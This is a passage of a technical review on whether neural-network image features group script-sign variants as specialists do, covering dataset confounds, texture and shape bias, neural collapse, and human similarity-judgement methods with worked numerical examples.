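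The agreement is encouraging, but the team calculated the score from the plotted positions, which can exaggerate gaps. Calculating it from the features would be just as easy. The mix of diagnoses also differed between the hospitals. Dermatofibroma, a benign growth, made up 38 per cent of the slides from one and 26 per cent from the other, so some of the separation by hospital could reflect differences in the patients' diagnoses.

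### Texture and local shape

Gerhards and Konrad explained their first plot by saying that such networks rely mainly on colour and texture and treat outlines as secondary. That was a common view at the time, largely because of an experiment that Geirhos and colleagues published in 2019. They made images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of a clock. People usually named the shape, while networks trained on ImageNet usually named the texture.

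Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found several flaws in that experiment. The textures also contained colours and pieces of outline, and they covered the background as well as the object, which gave the network more information about texture than shape. People answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

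Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid of squares and shuffled them. A grid of three by three destroys the overall layout, and one of six by six also breaks up smaller parts. They used a smoothing filter to reduce texture and turned pictures grey to remove colour. Twenty people and a range of networks then sorted the pictures into 16 categories. These are the shares of their original accuracy that they kept:

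| What was disrupted | People | ResNet50, basic training | ResNet50, modern training | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | 97% | 83% | 94% | 80% |
| Local shape | 76% | 28% | 62% | 22% |
| Texture | 98% | 80% | 87% | 76% |
| Colour | 100% | 92% | 95% | 86% |

The networks depended most on local shape, but modern training greatly reduced that dependence. In all four conditions, MobileNetV3, a later relative of the network in the bee study, lost more accuracy than any other network tested.

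ResNet50 also depended more on colour when the team trained it on medical images, and more on texture when they trained it on satellite and aerial images. We therefore can't infer from a finding about photographs of animals what a network trained on images of clay tablets will depend on.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further problems with the mixed images. People often disagreed about which texture they saw, with an agreement score of 0.29, where 1 is perfect. When all of the networks' usual categories were allowed, their answers matched the intended shape only 4 per cent of the time and the intended texture 21 per cent of the time. The original scoring hid these low rates because it included only a short list of categories. It also reported a ratio, so a network that recognised 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures got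 the same score as one that recognised 80 and 20 per cent.

Kim and colleagues built a new set of 6,000 images that show either a shape or a texture, and scored networks by how high the right answer ranked among all categories. A standard ResNet50 had a texture preference of 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the older images. The new figure also depends on the categories, since the team chose ten with distinctive shapes and ten with distinctive textures, but it undermines the idea of a strong built-in preference for texture.

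These revisions weaken Gerhards and Konrad's explanation but not their observation. A white speck inside a black stroke is a tiny, sharp-edged shape, so a network that depends on local shape could respond to it as readily as one that depends on texture. The experiments also don't directly answer the question about variants, because Burgert's team measured how often networks still chose the right category. A change in colour or sharpness could leave the chosen category unchanged and still move an image to a different cluster, because features can change without affecting the class scores.

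### Changing one thing at a time

The quickest check is to recolour the existing plot by source, scanner, photographer and date. In the bee study, that alone exposed the problem. Recolouring can show that a cluster matches a source, but not whether the handwriting or the camera is responsible. Predicting the source from the features has the same limitation, because a classifier may recognise a museum by the handwriting of the scribes whose tablets the museum holds.

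To separate the causes, researchers have to change one and leave the rest alone. For backgrounds, they can cut out an object and paste it onto other surroundings. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) describes a test that combined 800 objects and 800 backgrounds into 6,400 pictures, with each object on several kinds of background, such as sky and trees. The researchers also kept the original photograph, placed the object on plain grey, and pasted it back into its own surroundings. This last step is an important control because it shows whether marks left by cutting and blending affect the network's result.

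*On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) describes the drawbacks of each choice of new background. Computer-generated scenes may contain objects that nobody asked for. Random noise and painted textures avoid this, but they look unlike ordinary photographs, so a network may respond to that difference. The study also tried a patchwork of several real backgrounds.

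For signs in ink, a researcher could paste the strokes from one papyrus image onto another and check whether the sign's nearest neighbours in feature space change. This is harder with clay, because a wedge is a dent in the surface and has no clean edge to cut along. Masking the parts of adjacent signs that show at the edges of a crop would be simpler and still useful.

Swapping backgrounds during training can also make a classifier rely less on them. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes a program that finds the object, fills the hole it leaves, and pastes objects onto randomly chosen backgrounds. The background then no longer helps to predict the class.

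Gerhards and Konrad normalised their images, which changes the suspected cause in every image at once. Pathologists similarly use stain normalisation, which adjusts the colours of all slides to a common standard. This does not correct differences in focus or resolution between scanners, and it may remove colour that matters for the diagnosis. Others correct the features instead of the images, for instance by removing average differences between centres. Kömen and colleagues found that both approaches reduced errors caused by differences between hospitals but did not eliminate them.

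A researcher can also deliberately increase the differences. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) simulates measured changes in the most common tissue stain and records how a model's predictions shift. The red bees were a crude version of this test. A subtler version could add print-like specks to the digital tracings and check whether the tracings then cluster with the printed signs on the plot.

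The cleanest comparison uses two images of the same object. A public dataset called PLISM contains closely matching slices of the same tissue samples, prepared with 13 staining methods and scanned on seven machines. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) used it to test seven pathology models. For each patch, the researchers checked whether the nearest of 256 candidates from another scanner showed the same spot. It did 75 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Across stains, the figure was 56 to 83 per cent, although these slices came from neighbouring layers of tissue and did not contain exactly the same cells.

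The researchers then trained the models further, bringing the features of matching spots closer together and pushing those of different spots apart. Afterwards, the nearest candidate was correct more than 99 per cent of the time across scanners and 88 to 93 per cent across stains, including scanners and stains absent from the training data. The average PathoROB index rose from 0.470 to 0.836 for Phikon-v2 and from 0.861 to 0.909 for Virchow2. The index gains may be somewhat overstated, because the team used the same index to choose which version of each model to keep. On one of the datasets, the share of neighbours from the same biological class fell slightly for every model after the extra training.

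Palaeographers could run the simplest part of this test without training a model. They could photograph a few dozen tablets a second time with another museum's equipment, then check whether each sign's nearest neighbour is its own second photograph or a photograph of a different sign taken with the same camera. For printed sign lists, they could print a digital tracing, scan it and make the same comparison.

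When each collection holds only one variant, researchers need new images. Recolouring cannot show whether the clusters reflect the variant or the collection, and any correction that removes the collection from the features will also remove the variant. When collections hold several variants each, researchers can compare signs within a single collection, or shuffle the variant labels within it to see what results to expect by chance.

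## Does training on class names keep the variants within a class apart?

Training rewards the network only for naming the class, so it might not separate the variants within a class, even if a team could remove every trace of the scanner and museum from its images.

### Why the variants might merge

Most classifiers learn by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct label. Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, studied networks that give a probability to each subclass and add these up to get the probability of the class. Suppose such a network sees a crossed 7 and gives 0.3 to "crossed 7" and 0.6 to "plain 7", and therefore 0.9 to "7". The loss for the subclass label splits into two parts:

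−log p(crossed 7) = −log p(7) − log p(crossed, given that it is a 7)

In numbers, 1.204 = 0.105 + 1.099. Training on class names uses only the first term, 0.105, so the loss never directly rewards the network for telling the forms apart.

Long training may even shrink differences that the network had at first. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of network on seven standard image sets and continued long after the networks had almost stopped making mistakes on the training images. The features of each class moved closer to their mean, and the class means moved towards equal distances from one another, a pattern they called neural collapse. If the collapse were complete, all forms of a sign would have identical features, and all signs would be equally far apart.

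Two averages describe how far the collapse has gone:

W = average over all images of ‖xᵢ − m_c‖²

B = average over all classes of ‖m_c − m‖²

Here xᵢ is the features of image i, m_c is the mean of its class and m is the mean of all the classes. W is the scatter within classes and B is the scatter between them. Suppose plain 7s lie at (5, 3), crossed 7s at (5, −3), and two forms of 1 at (−5, 3) and (−5, −3), with equal numbers of each. Then W is 9, B is 25 and W/B is 0.36. If further training shrinks the second feature from ±3 to ±0.05, W falls to 0.0025 and W/B to 0.0001. The two forms of 7 are then only 0.1 apart, while the 7s and 1s are still 10 apart.

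Papyan and colleagues reported a slightly different ratio, Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C, in which Σ_W and Σ_B are the full tables of within-class and between-class covariance, † marks a pseudoinverse, and C is the number of classes. Because of the pseudoinverse, the ratio counts scatter only along directions in which the class means differ. In the example, the class means differ only in the first feature and the forms only in the second, so the ratio is 0 both before and after the shrinkage. A low value therefore doesn't prove that the variants have merged. In a classifier with 206 classes and 2,048 features, the class means differ along at most 205 directions, and the ratio ignores scatter along the rest. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (Galanti, György and Hutter, 2021) used a simpler measure, the variance within classes relative to the distance between their means, which includes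 scatter in every direction.

Much of the theory of neural collapse assumes that training can set the features of each training image freely, regardless of what the image shows. It therefore predicts collapse however varied a class is. Wu and Mondelli (2025) took the data into account in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*. They proved for a three-layer network that the features of each class have approximately collapsed whenever the training loss and its gradient are both small, and that the smaller they are, the closer the collapse is to complete.

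Real networks vary widely in how completely their classes collapse. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that the ratio in the original measurements ranged from about 0.0001 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to above 1 on a reduced version of ImageNet. Collapse was thus most complete on MNIST, whose images are the most like the 7s in the example. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* rejects the idea that each class shrinks to a single point, based on features from actual networks.

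### Recovering classes that the labels had merged

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) directly tested which differences within a class remain after training. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs with little regard to meaning, such as airplanes with dogs and deer with trucks. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels until it made no mistakes on the training images. By the usual measures, its features had collapsed into five groups.

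But the average squared distances showed that early in training, images drew together mainly by their original class. The merged labels later pulled airplanes and dogs towards each other, yet at the end airplanes were still closer on average to other airplanes than to dogs. When the researchers ran t-SNE on one merged class at a time, they saw two clear clusters, one for each original class. The clusters were still there after 1,000 passes through the training data.

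To put a number on this, Yang and colleagues tried to recover the ten classes without using their labels:

1. They projected the features of each merged class onto two dimensions with t-SNE.
2. They used k-means to divide the points into two clusters.
3. They treated the clusters as new labels and trained a linear classifier, which uses weighted sums of the features, to predict them.
4. They compared its predictions for unseen test images with the original ten labels.

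The classifier was right more than 93 per cent of the time, about as often as a network trained on all ten labels from the start. Clustering the coordinates of a t-SNE plot is usually a bad idea, but here the researchers could use independent labels to check for false clusters. They also knew in advance that each merged class contained two groups, whereas a palaeographer usually would not know how many groups a sign contains.

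A merged class of deer and trucks also varies far more than a sign whose opening wedge can be written in two ways. CIFAR-100 allows a fairer comparison because its 100 classes come in 20 natural groups of five. When Yang and colleagues trained a network on these groups, the t-SNE plots separated only some of the classes within them. Bicycles and motorcycles were mixed but stood apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters were also mixed, while the other three invertebrates in their group were more distinct. When the researchers instead merged the 100 classes at random, the plots separated the original classes much better.

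Pirovano and colleagues' work suggests a reason for the contrast in CIFAR-100. A network can tell animals from vehicles by detecting paws and wheels, without learning how cats differ from dogs. If the task is to separate cats and trucks from dogs and cars, paws and wheels no longer distinguish the classes, so the network has to learn finer differences. They tested this idea by measuring the accuracy of small networks, not distances between features, so their results support this explanation only indirectly. Variants of a sign usually share most of their wedges, which makes a sign more like a natural group than a random one. The 93 per cent is therefore probably too optimistic a guide to what a sign classifier retains, and the mixture of crabs and lobsters is probably a better one.

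The result also depends on the network and its training settings. DenseNet, another common design, kept the merged classes apart much as ResNet did. VGG, an older design, didn't separate them even early in training, and Yang and colleagues could not explain why. Some choices of learning rate and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, preserved more structure than others. Yang and colleagues proved that a simple network with one hidden layer keeps well-separated groups apart under a shared label, but only for artificial data and a limited number of training steps.

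### Small differences that a classifier can still use

A linear classifier can still recover variants that have collapsed together because it can give any feature as large a weight as it needs. In the earlier example, the two forms of 7 collapsed to (5, 0.05) and (5, −0.05). If the second feature of each image varies around its form's value with a standard deviation of 0.005, the sign of that feature still sorts practically every 7 correctly, even though the forms are a hundred times closer to each other than to the 1s.

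It matters more what else varies within the class. Suppose the network has another 100 features that register cracks, lighting and the like, and each varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. They add 2 to the average squared distance between any two 7s:

| | Only the form varies | Cracks and lighting vary too |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared distance, same form | 0.00005 | 2.00005 |
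| Average squared distance, different forms | 0.01005 | 2.01005 |
| Ratio of the two | 201 | 1.005 |
| Classifier that reads the second feature | Nearly always right | Nearly always right |

Yang and colleagues used the same ratio in some of their experiments, and took a value near 1 to mean that a class has no finer structure. In the left column, an image's nearest neighbours all share its form, and t-SNE can show two clusters because it adjusts to the local scale. In the right column, the nearest neighbours share its form only slightly more often than by chance, and a t-SNE plot would almost certainly show one cloud. The network encodes the difference between the forms equally well in both cases. But in the right column that difference hardly affects which images count as alike, so it would be misleading to say that this network groups the 7s by form.

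### Life stages and sexes within a species

The most extensive evidence since then comes from biology. In *BioCLIP 2*, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 214 million pictures of organisms from about 952,000 taxonomic groups, mostly species. A second network turned each label, which gave the organism's names from kingdom down to species, into a list of numbers the same length as the image features. Training moved each image's features closer to the numbers for its own label and away from those for other labels. The labels did not mention sex or age.

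The researchers then tested the network on juvenile and adult animals and on male and female birds, and compared versions trained on 1, 10, 50 and 214 million images. With more training images, a classifier that had learned a species from juveniles got better at recognising the adults. The network's features also got better at distinguishing juveniles from adults, so the differences within a species were not lost.

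Gu and colleagues measured the separation with the Fisher ratio, which divides the squared distance between two group means by the sum of the groups' variances:

F = ‖m_A − m_B‖² / (σ_A² + σ_B²)

The ratio F rose with the amount of data. Juveniles and adults moved closer together, but each group tightened proportionally more. For instance, if the squared distance falls from 4 to 1 and the summed variances fall from 2 to 0.25, F rises from 2 to 4. Distance alone would have suggested that the network was merging the two groups.

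The differences between life stages and between sexes also came closer to being at right angles to the differences between species. The loss depends only on the dot products of an image's features with each label's vector, so a change at right angles to all the label vectors does not affect the loss. Training can therefore leave such differences alone, but Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof it will separate them more cleanly. The argument is also only approximate, because with 952,000 labels and 768 features there is almost certainly no direction at right angles to every label vector. It can apply only to the labels with a substantial predicted probability for an image.

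*BioCLIP 2* shows that collapse is not inevitable, even after very extensive training, but it is unclear how far this applies to a sign classifier. Gu and colleagues say their network avoided collapse because related species share part of their labels and because there are far more classes than features. A typical sign classifier has unrelated labels and more features than classes, the conditions under which theorists expect collapse. The network also began as a general model trained on captioned pictures from the web, and its later training included some of these pictures. Captions sometimes mention that an animal is young or female, so training on species names may not be the only reason the variants stayed apart. Male and female birds also often differ far more visibly than two forms of BI do.

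Mehta and Bonner found that their networks agreed best with people after training on very broad classes, but they too note that recognising finer categories requires learning more than a few broad distinctions.

### Choosing the layer and the training

Collapse has been studied most in the layer before the output, which is also the layer that most plots of variants use. An earlier layer may keep the variants farther apart. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (2023) found that the scatter within classes falls steadily through the early layers and then levels off. Using a layer one or two steps earlier may therefore change little, and the features in much earlier layers mostly describe local detail. On CIFAR-100, the scatter did not fall significantly during training, so researchers need to measure it in their own network.

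Mehta and Bonner chose each network's layer using 370 kinds of object and calculated its score on the other 1,484, to avoid favouring a layer that did well by chance. A palaeographer could choose the layer using a few signs whose forms specialists have already sorted, then use that layer for the remaining signs.

Shorter training should usually preserve more of the differences between variants, since in Yang and colleagues' experiments the structure of the images appeared before the labels overrode it. Developers have a reason to train longer, however, because Papyan and colleagues found that test accuracy typically rose by another third of a percentage point after the networks stopped making mistakes on the training images. A team that wants to study variants could save copies of the network during training and compare them. Changing the loss may help less, because researchers have observed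 collapse with both cross-entropy and squared error. *BioCLIP 2* did worse on every test when Gu and colleagues replaced its training method with cross-entropy on plain class labels, but that network had an unusually large number of classes to learn.

Data augmentation, which Papyan and colleagues did not use, adds altered copies of the training images. This works against complete collapse by making each class more varied, but the scatter that remains may reflect the alterations rather than the handwriting. Augmentation can also remove the difference a specialist cares about. Adding slanted copies of every sign under the same label, for example, trains the network to ignore slant, one of the features that distinguished the owls in Harhotep's tomb.

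### Training images and unseen images

Training acts directly on the features of the training images and only indirectly on those of new ones. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that training images collapsed but that the scatter of test images did not become negligible in any of their experiments. With larger training sets, test images became less scattered and training images more scattered. In the AIhub interview *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), researchers who study collapse said that test images do collapse, but much more slowly. Galanti and colleagues also reported collapse in new images. The disagreement seems to be partly about how small the scatter must be to count as collapse, and all sides allow for test images being more scattered than training images.

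A plot of training images may therefore hide variants that new images would show. It can also show groups that don't exist. Yang and colleagues randomly split each CIFAR-10 class in two and gave the halves different labels. The training images began to separate into 20 groups, although nothing visible distinguished the halves. The network must have memorised which image had which label, so it could not have sorted new images the same way. If a plot mixes training and unseen images, as the one in *DeepScribe* does, a tight core with a looser fringe may be the training images surrounded by the unseen ones. Plotting only images from tablets not used in training avoids all three problems.

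If no clusters appear even then, the projection may not show them, or other differences within the class may outweigh the differences between forms, as in the right column of the table. A linear classifier trained on examples that a specialist has sorted can show whether the features still contain information about the form. This classifier, too, must be tested on unseen images, because with 2,048 features it can normally fit any division of up to 2,049 training examples into two groups, even a random one, and few signs have that many examples.

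## How are human judgements of likeness collected, and how closely do networks match them?

To find out whether a network groups signs as specialists do, researchers first need a record of what specialists think. They can collect one in at least five ways. For 30 examples of one sign, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | What the person does | Work for 30 examples | What the record loses |
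|---|---|---|---|
| Named variants | Labels each example from a fixed list | 30 labels | Which variants are close to each other |
| Free sorting | Makes as many piles as seem right | 1 sort | Degrees of likeness |
| Pairwise rating | Scores each pair, for instance from 1 to 9 | 435 ratings | Consistency, because people use the scale differently |
| Spatial arrangement | Puts similar examples close together on a screen | 1 layout or more | Likenesses that do not fit in two dimensions |
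| Odd-one-out task | Picks the least similar of three | Up to 4,060 choices | The size of each difference |

A printed sign list such as Labat's belongs in the first row because it records only which forms one scholar distinguished. Suppose a list has three forms of a sign and ten of the 30 examples belong to each. Of the 435 pairs, 135 then count as the same form and the other 300 count as equally different. The imaginary matching and misordering networks would both agree perfectly with such a list, because they differ only in how they arrange the three forms. Large databases have the same limitation. *A Large-Scale Dataset of Annotated Cuneiform Sign Images for Digital Palaeography* supplies each sign's name, its reading in the text and its period, so two pictures can be compared only by whether they share a label.

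Free sorting doesn't require a list, but one person's piles also show only whether two examples belong together, not how alike they are. Measuring degrees of likeness requires many people to sort the same examples, and few ancient scripts have 20 specialists who could do this. If 18 out of 20 people put the plain and flagged 7s together and only 3 put the plain and crossed 7s together, the counts show that people judge the plain 7 to be closer to the flagged form than to the crossed one.

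Pairwise ratings record degrees of likeness directly, but the work grows with the square of the number of images. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, studied 360 photographs of rocks, twelve for each of 30 geological types. These form 64,620 pairs, most of which had only one or two human ratings. Networks' scores matched the ratings of individual pairs only modestly, but much better after the researchers averaged the ratings by rock type. Two hundred examples of one sign would form 19,900 pairs, and a specialist spending five seconds on each would need about 28 hours to rate them all once.

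Spatial arrangement is much faster, since one layout of 30 signs gives all 435 pairwise distances. But the layout is two-dimensional, like a t-SNE plot, and can't always show every likeness accurately, so researchers may need several layouts of different subsets.

The odd-one-out task avoids rating scales. The largest collection of odd-one-out judgements, THINGS, contains 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people, as Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) describe in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*. It uses 1,854 photographs, each of a different kind of object, and covers less than half a per cent of the roughly 1.06 billion possible triplets. A single choice also doesn't show how difficult it was, so Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, also recorded how long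 people took and treated slow answers as a sign of uncertainty.

People can make a forced choice for reasons the researchers did not intend. In a control experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, participants chose which of two new pictures would activate a feature of a network. The example pictures they were given carried almost no information, so they should have been right half the time. They were right 60.0 per cent of the time for one network and 53.6 per cent for another, apparently by ruling out the wrong answer. Similarly, a specialist shown two dark photographs and a light one might pick the light one, whatever the signs look like. Adding some triplets that differ only in the photography would show how often this happens.

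### The network's answer

A network takes the odd-one-out test by comparing its features for the three images. The two most similar images form a pair, and the third is the odd one out. To get probabilities instead of a single answer, researchers apply the softmax function to the three similarities:

P(a is the odd one out) = E(b,c) / [E(b,c) + E(a,c) + E(a,b)], where E(x,y) = exp(S(x,y)/T)

Here S(x,y) is the similarity of images x and y, so a is likely to be the odd one out when b and c are alike. A low temperature, T, concentrates the probability on the most likely choice, and a high one brings all three probabilities closer to a third.

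In the matching network, the features of the plain, flagged and crossed 7s were (5, 0), (5, 1) and (5, 6). The cosine similarity is 0.981 for plain and flagged, 0.778 for flagged and crossed, and 0.640 for plain and crossed. With a temperature of 0.1, the exponentials are about 18,200, 2,390 and 600. Dividing each by their total gives a probability of 0.86 that the crossed 7 is the odd one out, 0.11 for the plain 7 and 0.03 for the flagged one. With a temperature of 1, the probabilities would be 0.40, 0.32 and 0.28. The task separates the three imaginary networks, all of which had perfect accuracy:

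| Network | Crossed 7 is odd | Plain 7 is odd | Flagged 7 is odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Misordering | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| Merging | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Which 7 is the odd one out depends on the measure of similarity. Some researchers use the dot product, which is cosine similarity without dividing by the lists' lengths. In the matching network, the dot product is 25 for plain and flagged, 25 for plain and crossed, and 31 for flagged and crossed. The plain 7 would then be the odd one out, but only because its list is the shortest.

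The choice of similarity measure also matters for real networks. CLIP is a family of networks trained to match pictures with their captions. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2023) used cosine similarity and found that the ResNet50 version of CLIP agreed with people on 52.8 per cent of THINGS triplets. Avitan and Golan (2025) used the dot product in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* and got 47.8 per cent for the same network. The studies may differ in other details, but the measure probably accounts for much of the gap.

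### How far people agree with one another

No network could predict every choice, because people often disagree about which image is the odd one out. The noise ceiling estimates the best score a network could reach given this disagreement. Avitan and Golan calculated it for THINGS from about 30 people who had all judged the same 1,000 triplets. For each person and triplet, they checked whether that person's answer matched the most common answer among the others. The answers matched in 67.8 per cent of cases on average, which gives the noise ceiling.

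Suppose that, for one triplet, 20 people pick the crossed 7, seven pick the flagged one and three pick the plain one. If any one person is left out, the crossed 7 is still the most common answer among the rest. The 20 people who chose it match that answer and the other 10 don't, so the agreement rate is 66.7 per cent. Guessing would be right 33.3 per cent of the time, so with a ceiling of 67.8 per cent, a network can score at most about 34 points above chance.

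Other ways of measuring agreement give different figures for the same answers. Two people picked at random from those 30 would agree only 49 per cent of the time. A network scored against the most common answer to each triplet, instead of against individual answers, could reach 100 per cent. In the 2024 study, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared networks with the majority answer, which individuals often depart from. This helps explain how some networks scored up to 68.6 per cent on a task where people agreed with one another only 61.9 per cent of the time.

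A noise ceiling applies only to the people and images used to calculate it, so specialists need their own. Measured rates of agreement among palaeographers are hard to find, which makes it difficult to interpret a figure such as the 83 per cent that Yugay and colleagues reported for cuneiform style. If two experts each departed from the consensus on 10 per cent of signs, independently of each other, and had only two styles to choose from, they would agree on 82 per cent of signs (0.9² + 0.1²). The network would then be about as good as a second expert. If each expert departed on only 2 per cent, they would agree on 96 per cent, and the network would be much worse than a second expert.

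To measure this for judgements of likeness, researchers could give several specialists the same triplets and repeat some of them a few weeks later. This would separate hesitation, where a specialist's own answers change, from real disagreement, where specialists consistently differ from each other. With three specialists, the ceiling would be rough, because when two of them disagree there is no majority to compare the third with.

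Experts and novices may also judge by different features. The rock study is only indirect evidence of this, because its classification data came from learners, not geologists. Sanders and colleagues used the human similarity ratings to place each rock in an eight-dimensional space. They then used the distances between rocks to predict how learners had classified 120 rocks into ten types. The predictions explained 83.5 per cent of the variation in the learners' answers. Adding five properties known to help distinguish the types, and letting the model weight every dimension separately, raised this to 92.1 per cent.

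Some of the gain comes from the extra flexibility, since the larger model had 16 adjustable numbers instead of 3. But people learning to tell types apart may also attend to details that barely affect their impression of overall likeness. A palaeographer who dates tablets by the angle of one wedge might do the same, and would then answer differently when asked about a sign's overall appearance than when asked about its form.

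### Scores before and after rescaling

A network's features may include what people attend to but give it too little weight, as in the previous section's example, where 100 features for cracks and lighting outweighed the one for the form of the 7. Researchers therefore often also test a linearly rescaled version of the features, in which each new feature is a weighted sum of the old ones. They choose the weights that make people's choices most probable under the softmax formula, then test the result on images they left out of the fitting.

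Rescaling can shrink the features for cracks and enlarge the one for form. It could not correct the hypothetical misordering network, where the crossed 7 lies between the other two, because a linear transformation would keep it between them.

Avitan and Golan tested 20 networks on THINGS with increasingly flexible rescaling. These five show the pattern:

| Network | Features unchanged | One weight per feature | Full linear rescaling |
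|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet50 | 47.8% | 55.8% | 59.6% |
| ViT-L/16, an image classifier | 53.7% | 55.6% | 59.3% |
| DINOv2 Large, trained without labels | 41.3% | 52.8% | 56.5% |
| ResNet50, an image classifier | 45.7% | 50.8% | 55.6% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, an image classifier | 36.9% | 39.9% | 50.7% |

Rescaling moves ResNet50, the design that Verwimp's team used for cuneiform, from 36 to 65 per cent of the way between guessing and the noise ceiling. Even the best network remains 8 points below the ceiling. Rescaling also narrows the gap between the best and worst of the 20 networks from 17 points to 9.

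Comparing a network's unchanged features with human judgements tests whether it groups images as people do. Rescaling the features to fit those judgements tests the weaker claim that the features contain enough information to reconstruct human judgements. For ResNet50, full rescaling involves about 4.2 million weights, nearly as many as the 4.5 million human choices available for fitting them.

Fitting a network to human judgements from one task can also improve its match to judgements from another. In the 2023 study, Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a larger CLIP network to odd-one-out choices, then compared it with distances from two experiments in which people had arranged pictures on a screen. Fitting raised the rank correlation from 0.36 to 0.73 in one experiment and from 0.36 to 0.64 in the other.

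Results on other material are mixed. In the rock study, Sanders and colleagues rotated and stretched each network's space to fit eight dimensions of human perception. The average correlation was 0.54 for ResNet50 and 0.76 for the best vision-language model, which takes in pictures and answers in text. ResNet50 matched human perception fairly well on grain size (0.76) and lightness (0.69) but almost not at all on the range from red to green (0.01).

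The vision-language models rated likeness from 1 to 9, as the human participants had. A space built from the ratings of one model, GPT-4o, explained 89.5 per cent of the variation in the learners' classifications, compared with 83.5 per cent for one built from human ratings. The team suggests that the model's ratings are a less noisy version of human ones. That is possible, given how few people rated each pair, but it doesn't mean that GPT-4o would judge rocks more like a geologist.

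In *Aligned Machine* (2026), people compared pairs of images, and networks matched their judgements 58.5 to 63.5 per cent of the time. The paper used only 100 comparisons of this kind, so each figure is uncertain by nearly ten points either way and is weak evidence for ranking one network above another.

*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) used grouping tasks to measure whether networks make the same mistakes as people, beyond the overlap expected from their accuracy. Of 34 models that were more accurate than people, 30 shared fewer mistakes with people than people shared with one another. Their median consistency with people was 78 per cent of the human level. The other four, led by Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the human level. Some current models can therefore make human-like judgements, though these are large commercial systems, not classifiers trained on a few thousand signs.

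### When the best-fitting network is the wrong one

Researchers often treat the network that best predicts human choices as the one most like human perception. Avitan and Golan tested this inference with artificial participants whose inner workings they knew. They fitted each of the 20 networks to the THINGS choices and set its temperature so that its answers varied as much as people's do. Each network in turn then generated answers to a set of new triplets. They fitted all 20 networks, including the one that had generated the answers, from scratch to some of these answers and compared how well each predicted the rest. If predictive accuracy identified the right network, the one that generated the answers should have predicted best.

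With a few thousand triplets, the network that had produced the answers fitted them best less than 20 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a network picked at random. It did so less than half the time with 100,000 triplets, and less than 80 per cent of the time with 4.2 million. The mistakes were systematic, with the ResNet50 version of CLIP often fitting best when another network had produced the answers. That version also fits the human data best.

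Reducing every network to 500 principal components did not help, so the number of weights was not the main cause. The problem was worst for networks whose features had to change a lot to fit human choices. After fitting, very different networks had lost much of what distinguished them.

In a larger set of 30 networks, the best-matching network was not a reliable guide to how the source network had been trained. Even with 4.2 million triplets, the two belonged to the same group (trained on labels, without labels or on captions) only 73.7 per cent of the time. Real experiments are harder still, because the human visual system is not among the candidates.

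Less flexible rescaling made it easier to identify the right network but lowered the average accuracy of the predictions. Software that suggests similar signs to specialists can use whatever predicts their choices best, but a team that wants to claim its classifier groups signs as specialists do should report the score for unchanged features first, because nobody has adjusted those to fit the specialists' answers. Even with one weight per feature, ResNet50 would need 2,048 weights, which is a lot to fit to a few hundred expert choices.

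Avitan and Golan also recommend choosing images on which the candidate networks give different answers. If every network picks the crossed 7 as the odd one out, a specialist's answer cannot show which one matches human judgement best. Researchers can also run the same kind of simulation before recruiting anyone, to check whether their planned number of triplets is enough to identify the right network.

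### Likeness changes with the comparison

All these scores assume that a single number can express how alike two images are. The psychologist Amos Tversky challenged this in 1977, as Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) recount in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*. The distance from A to B always equals the distance from B to A, but Tversky pointed to evidence that human judgements can be asymmetric. For instance, someone might find a hurried, simplified sign very like the standard form, yet find the standard form less like the hurried one. Tversky also argued that likeness depends on context, whereas the distance between two points stays the same whatever other images are present.

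Robert Nosofsky replied in 1986 that distances can match human judgements very well if the weight of each dimension can change with the context. His reply answers the point about context but not the one about asymmetry.

Born and colleagues built Nosofsky's idea into a neural network. In one of their examples, the three images show a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. A model that ignores context pairs the cart with the canoe, since both are vehicles, and picks the dog as the odd one out. When a picture of a deer provides the context, people pick the canoe, because the other two pictures contain animals. The team's model uses the features of the context image to calculate a new set of weights for comparing the other three. These are its scores, with and without that step:

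| Network | Unchanged | Rescaled, no context | Rescaled, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| SigLIP, trained on images with captions | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| ViT, an image classifier | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |

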